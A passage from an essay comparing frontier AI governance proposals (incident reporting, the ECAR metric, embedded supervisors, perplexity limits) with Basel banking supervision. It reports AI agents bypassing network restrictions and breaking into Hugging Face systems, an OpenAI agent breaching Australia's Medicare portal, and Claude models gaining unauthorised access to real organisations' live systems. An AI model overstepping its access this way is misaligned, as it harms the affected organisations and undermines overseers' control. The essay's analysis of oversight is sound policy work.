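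Ho and colleagues left open who should belong. A few frontier states could act quickly on an urgent risk, but a club of friendly countries might find it harder to bring in others later. They also worried about whether such a body could keep pace with AI, since models that had been at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. The Basel Committee, by comparison, took almost six years to write Basel II.

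### The tools of Basel III

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) borrows tools from financial regulation and mostly leaves the diplomacy aside. Macro-prudential rules address risks to the whole financial system rather than the soundness of one bank. Mehta thinks AI governance lacks an equivalent because it examines one model or one release at a time. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any single company can respond. The proposal covers AI that developers use internally, since the most capable versions often run inside the company first and most rules apply only at release.

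Under Mehta's proposal, each country would have a coordinator. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would send it reports of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a system was escaping control. The coordinator would rank each report by severity, look for similar reports from other companies and pass it to a standing group of experts on that kind of threat, who would already have a plan to follow. In the United States, reports would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency (also abbreviated BIS), and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would do the technical evaluation. Neither body can currently require companies to report such incidents, so Mehta would begin with a voluntary pilot and hope that a law would follow. The EU AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute would do the same job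 in Europe.

Mehta's main indicator, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), plays the part of risk-weighted assets:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the amount of computation used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is the model's reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect, and is also measured relative to the industry leader.

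Mehta works through the example of an invented research agent, Model X, that about 400 researchers use inside one company. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The agent has broad access to tools, so A is about 0.70. Few people use it, but it writes code that feeds into other systems, so R is about 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. The company has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, so the coordinator uses the top of the plausible range for A (0.85) and R (0.25), which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵. That puts Model X in the strictest tier, which has two further requirements. All of Mehta's thresholds are illustrative.

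| Measure | Model X | Top-tier threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Weighted hours of adversarial testing | 588 | at least 1,000 |
| Alignment robustness (0 to 1) | 0.62 | at least 0.75 |

Testing hours are weighted by the testers' independence and access. The company's own team spent 1,200 hours with full access, which count as 360 after a 0.3 weight for independence. Contractors with less access contribute 196 hours, and a government institute with even less access contributes 32. The robustness score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Model X falls short on both weighted hours and robustness, so the company must restrict the agent's network connections, suspend its route into other systems until an independent audit, stop adding users or tools, and submit to an outside evaluation. Similarly, a bank that fell short would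 need more capital or fewer risky loans.

Measuring autonomy and reach against the industry's leader creates a problem. If a rival builds an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, the upper figure for Model X's autonomy falls from 0.85 to 0.425 and its ECAR falls to 3.2 × 10²⁵. Model X then leaves the top tier even though the model itself has not changed. Mehta sees the moving scale as an advantage, and his separate rule for tightening controls when the whole industry advances quickly might compensate. But the 1988 accord did not lower the weight on one bank's loans when another bank made riskier ones.

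A company could also meet the testing requirement without outsiders, but its own team's hours would count at a weight of 0.3, so it would need 3,334 of them. Mehta would give repeated tests less credit. He also models a safeguard against gaming on Basel's output floor. Standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach would limit how far a company could lower its own figure, and it would have to disclose both that figure and the one from the tables.

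He applies five other parts of bank regulation to AI in less detail. The most important developers would face stricter requirements, as the most important banks do, and controls would tighten when AI capabilities surged. Companies would publish safety results and prepare shutdown plans, and governments would employ enough machine-learning experts to check what companies told them.

Internationally, Mehta relies on baseline standards, mutual recognition between coordinators, a public record of each country's progress, and export controls against countries that stay out. He thinks the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction could deter much of the arbitrage. He has in effect drafted the contents of an accord, but he says little about the committee that would have to agree on it.

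### A supervisor inside the company

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, took a different idea from banking in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, citing the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei wants governments to require this of other frontier AI companies. He lists as later steps common standards among companies in democracies and coordination with authoritarian governments.

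*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) replied a month later that an evaluator with a desk in the building is still only an auditor. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, can move from asking questions to giving orders, and can ultimately stop the bank from doing something. This is a large difference, since West Germany's Supervisory Office could close Herstatt and no auditor could have. But the office could also have ordered a special audit months earlier, and it did not. The paper makes a similar point about Credit Suisse, whose supervisor had worried about the bank for years before it collapsed in 2023.

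Under the proposal, supervisors would work inside each developer but be paid from a pooled fund. An unresolved concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body outside the company. The supervisors could stop a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting autonomous agents operate outside a test environment. The proposal also adapts the capital ratio's use of a published number and a threshold set in advance. Each developer would publish how long it took to build a system and how long an independent team took to check it, and state what checks it must finish before the next step.

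The paper is inconsistent about how powerful the independent body would be. In the main text, the body administers the fund, hears disputes and alone can extend an emergency stop. In the outline at the end, it is "not a regulator", and its power is to say publicly which companies have given proper answers about who controls their systems. The outline suggests five to seven members with no ties to the companies under review. They could judge published answers, but deciding whether to halt a training run is a much bigger job.

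The power to stop would come from a contract that took effect once enough developers had signed. Investors, insurers and customers could make supervision a condition of doing business, and a law would follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the New York Clearing House as a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, it examined its member banks and could expel those that failed. This shows that supervision can begin by agreement. But the Clearing House's 1974 recall rule served its members at the expense of banks abroad, and a contract among a few AI companies could similarly neglect outsiders.

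They refer to the Basel Committee mainly as the body that sets common standards for national supervisors, but their own design is closer to a supervisor than to a committee of supervisors.

### Herstatt or 2008

*Scaling and Sustaining Standards* gives Herstatt the most weight. It treats the failure as the trigger for the committee and predicts that a Basel-like effort on AI will do worse unless there are numerous warnings short of catastrophe. Skinner mentions Herstatt only in an endnote, as the catalyst for the committee. Mehta starts from the 2008 crisis and Basel III, and wants controls in place before a chain of failures begins. Ho and colleagues thought that some AI risks might need international action before they materialised. If they are right, it would be unwise to wait for an AI failure comparable to Herstatt's before acting, even though the Basel Committee was formed in response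 to such a failure.

Amodei and Rosenbacke et al. both wrote after a warning like Herstatt's collapse, though neither cites Herstatt. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Amodei wants every frontier company to act as if this had happened to it.

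The first steps in these proposals are modest. Amodei offers access, and Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish who can stop a system and how long checking takes. The supervisors of 1975 also started small, but they were public authorities with legal powers over the banks in their own countries, whereas the first steps proposed for AI depend on the companies.

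## Does AI have the conditions that made the Basel Committee work?

The Basel Committee's delegates had authority over banks in their own countries, and those countries held most of the world's international banking. The delegates shared warnings in private and had fourteen years after Herstatt to agree on a minimum capital ratio. In late 2026, AI has something like a forum and many warnings, but the other conditions are much weaker.

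### Powers at home

Supervisors could often put into practice what they agreed in Basel, because the law already let them license, inspect and close banks. The nearest thing to a committee of AI authorities is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator, according to a UK government press release. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

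The members work on how to test models. In 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, which Britain's AI Security Institute summarizes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how outside evaluators can choose benchmarks, make two sets of results comparable and draw out a model's best performance. This is useful groundwork, and the Basel Committee also spent years comparing definitions of capital before it agreed on a ratio. But the guidance doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

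Most of the institutes could not compel a developer to do anything either. The British and American ones depend on companies for access to unreleased models. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no frontier AI developer that had named anyone outside the company with the power to stop any of its activities.

The EU AI Office has more authority. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the office, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and as a last resort it can have a model withdrawn from the European market. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

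In banking terms, though, the AI Office is mostly a host authority, because the leading developers have their head offices in the United States. The American government relies on their promises. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of the main AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering giving the accord legal force. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

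BCCI's supervisors had a similar problem, because the parent authority, Luxembourg, was the least able to supervise the bank. But Luxembourg could not have supervised BCCI properly, whereas the United States could supervise its AI developers if Congress passed a law.

The Basel Committee has no powers either, as defenders of the network could point out. Dombret and Wünsch, two consultants, write in the journal Central Banking that the whole system of financial standards rests largely on trust, with no enforcement mechanism like the World Trade Organization's. This is true of the committee, but each of its members could punish a bank.

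The institutes might gain powers later. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which a network of institutes could pause the development of a model whose risks were unacceptable. The institutes' name changes suggest that governments are moving the other way. The American standards agency, NIST, also dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations, which will now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, according to MeriTalk. But a name is weak evidence, and any later rule would need good measurement anyway. The network could also be strengthened without new laws. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests joint funding, which could help pay for a secretariat. The BIS has always provided one for the Basel Committee.

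### A number like the capital ratio

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for more general limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

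A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To measure perplexity, researchers run the model on N tokens of text that it did not see in training. They then calculate its average loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, and lower is better. If the model always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If that probability is always one half, its perplexity is 2.

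*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that perplexity has kept working as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Unlike the limits on computing power in earlier proposals, perplexity also reflects better algorithms directly, at least in the first stage of training. The compute thresholds in Scholefield and colleagues' review differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and some researchers wanted to revise them every couple of months because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. But outsiders can count chips, whereas they have to rely on the developer for a perplexity figure.

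Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. The figures below for four OpenAI models come from Lorica and from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. The score is Anthropic's overall measure of capability.

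| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. This is a serious fault in a safety limit. The 1988 capital accord had a similar one, because it gave loans to financially weak and sound companies the same risk weight.

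Kaplan's other objections are about how developers would respond to the limit. They could easily adjust training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as strong. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models develop unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

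*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that even honest figures are hard to compare between companies, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models each give a sentence a total probability of 1 in 1,024, but one splits it into ten tokens and the other into five. The first model has a perplexity of 2 and the second 4, though they predicted the sentence equally well. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text that neither had trained on.

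Bank supervisors had similar trouble defining capital. They compromised and corrected some of the faults later, for example by adding a leverage ratio in Basel III to catch risks that the risk weights miss. Pachocki always intended perplexity to be one measurement among several. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. So the two companies disagree less than a list of objections suggests, and using a rough first measure alongside others would follow the Basel pattern fairly well.

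Even if nobody gamed the figures, a perplexity limit would differ from the capital ratio in a more basic way. The capital ratio compares a bank's risks with the funds it has to absorb losses. Perplexity estimates how strong a model is, so a limit on it is more like a cap on a bank's size. Under the 1988 accord, a bank that makes another $100 million of company loans needs another $8 million of capital. When a model's perplexity falls, nobody can say how much more safety it needs or in what units to measure it. Pachocki's milestone for understanding and monitoring would have to establish this, and it is the least developed part of the proposal. Britain's institute has acknowledged, in a passage that Scholefield and colleagues quote, that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A cap could still help people decide when to stop and check, but not when to start again.

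### Who would have to join

Dombret and Wünsch observe that in 1974 an agreement among the G10 countries could cover most of the global financial system. Frontier AI is even more concentrated. A few American companies make the strongest models, and their main challengers are Chinese, so an agreement between the two governments could cover nearly all frontier AI.

The Basel Committee's original members were mostly allies, and China joined only in 2009, thirty-five years after Herstatt collapsed. In AI, the United States and China are rivals, and the international network of AI safety institutes has no Chinese member. Amodei has written that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that the more ambitious forms of global agreement are unlikely.

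Rivals do sometimes agree. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 arrangement that let American and Soviet inspectors onto each other's missile sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training. Because the parties don't trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Such an agreement might be possible, but it would follow the model of arms control, whereas the founders of the Basel Committee relied on confidences between people who knew each other well. If Washington and Beijing do reach an agreement on AI, they will learn little from Basel about how to verify it.

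Market access also works differently. A foreign bank needs a licence to open a branch in New York, so American regulators can refuse it. An open model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, needs neither a licence nor a branch. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that their proposed supervisor would have no company to work inside once a model's parameters were public. OpenAI expects open models to come increasingly close to today's frontier and to spread widely. OpenAI competes with these models, but its prediction fits their record so far. The best open models, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the strongest closed ones. Limits on the frontier would therefore still give governments and companies time to repair the weaknesses that new models are good at finding.

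Developers can also choose where to work. If the European Union refuses to admit a new American model, the developer loses its European customers for that model, but it can still train the next one in Texas and use both for its own research. A German bank in the early 1970s could escape some rules by lending through Luxembourg, but Germany could still revoke its licence. Control over chips, which few governments have, gives more leverage than market access because it affects training as well as sales.

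Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, recommends conditional market access anyway, because it gives host countries some power over companies they could not otherwise reach. He also describes governments loosening their rules. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify the AI Act, and in May 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the Act's strictest duties for high-risk systems, in some cases until 2028. Systems in use before the new deadlines will be exempt. The US federal government now favors lighter regulation and wants to override state AI laws.

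The European delay matters less for frontier AI than the American changes do, because the postponed rules mainly cover particular uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, and most frontier developers are in the United States. The American changes also leave those developers little reason to move abroad. Regulatory arbitrage by relocation would become a problem if the United States later tightened its rules and other countries did not.

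Paech doubts that governments want the same thing from digital regulation. After 2008, financial supervisors could agree to aim for stability, but digital rules involve choices about privacy, free expression, competition and innovation that technical standards can't settle. Frontier AI safety is a narrower problem, and companies have a reason to want common rules for it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) argues that no developer can slow down alone without falling behind. Similarly, no country in the 1980s wanted to raise its banks' capital requirements alone. But in 1987 the United States and Britain could make their own deal and leave the others to follow. Only the United States is in a comparable position on AI, and it has chosen voluntary standards.

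### The Medicare breach

New York's banks learned of Herstatt's closure the same morning in June 1974, because payments stopped. By contrast, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, the Australian government did not learn of it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

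Australia and the United States both belong to the institutes' network, so their officials already had somewhere to talk. But the network's published work is about testing, and officials can share only what they know. The American agencies that Mehta would put in charge of incident reports cannot require companies to submit them. The foreign central bankers who warned Klasen about Herstatt in February 1974 had heard about its dealing from the market. They could do so because a bank's currency trades always involve another bank, whereas an AI developer may be the only party that knows what its agent did.

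Sometimes the developer doesn't know either. OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. After OpenAI disclosed that incident, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. One company's report led another to discover its own problem, which is good evidence for sharing warnings early. The Basel Committee's members learned from each other in much the same way.

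The Medicare breach is only one case, and its effects were minor, so telling the Australian government earlier might have changed little. A delay of about three months would still be dangerous if the next incident were worse or still under way. The September accord in Washington covers protections against unintended access to other systems, but it is voluntary. A legal duty to report incidents to the home authority and to any affected country would probably do more than a new forum. Australia could act alone to impose such a duty on companies that operate there. An international body could then pass on the reports and press countries without a reporting duty to adopt one.

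### Fourteen years

The banking system survived Herstatt's failure, so the supervisors had time to work slowly. They set up a forum within a year but didn't agree on a capital accord until 1988. If the institutes' network took as long to agree on a common limit, it would have one in 2038, 16 years after ChatGPT came out.

AI may not allow such a delay. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. The first serious failure might also be much larger than Herstatt. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly examined the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and concluded that the success in stopping it gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

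The usual reply is that governments can build a forum before the crisis, and the history supports this better than most accounts of Herstatt suggest. The Groupe de Contact dates from 1972, two years before Herstatt failed, and its members' habits helped the Basel Committee to start quickly. Paech makes the same case from later crises. The American authorities improvised when Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers got into trouble in 2008, but in the case of Silicon Valley Bank they could follow procedures they had prepared in advance, and the result was comparatively orderly. (They had prepared many of those procedures because of 2008, so the example is also a reminder of how often the preparation follows a disaster.)

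Demand for early action is greater in AI than it was in banking before 1974. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By September, executives were urging governments and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The institutes' network could respond with little effort by settling whom each government should call after an incident, what the developer should tell them and which information they would keep confidential. It could do this without a common measure or a Chinese member, though it would work better with one.

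Binding limits are much harder to prepare in advance. Governments would have to accept slowing their own companies before anything had gone badly wrong, and bank supervisors never did the equivalent. They agreed on a capital ratio only after the debt crisis of the 1980s, and even then two governments had to act first.
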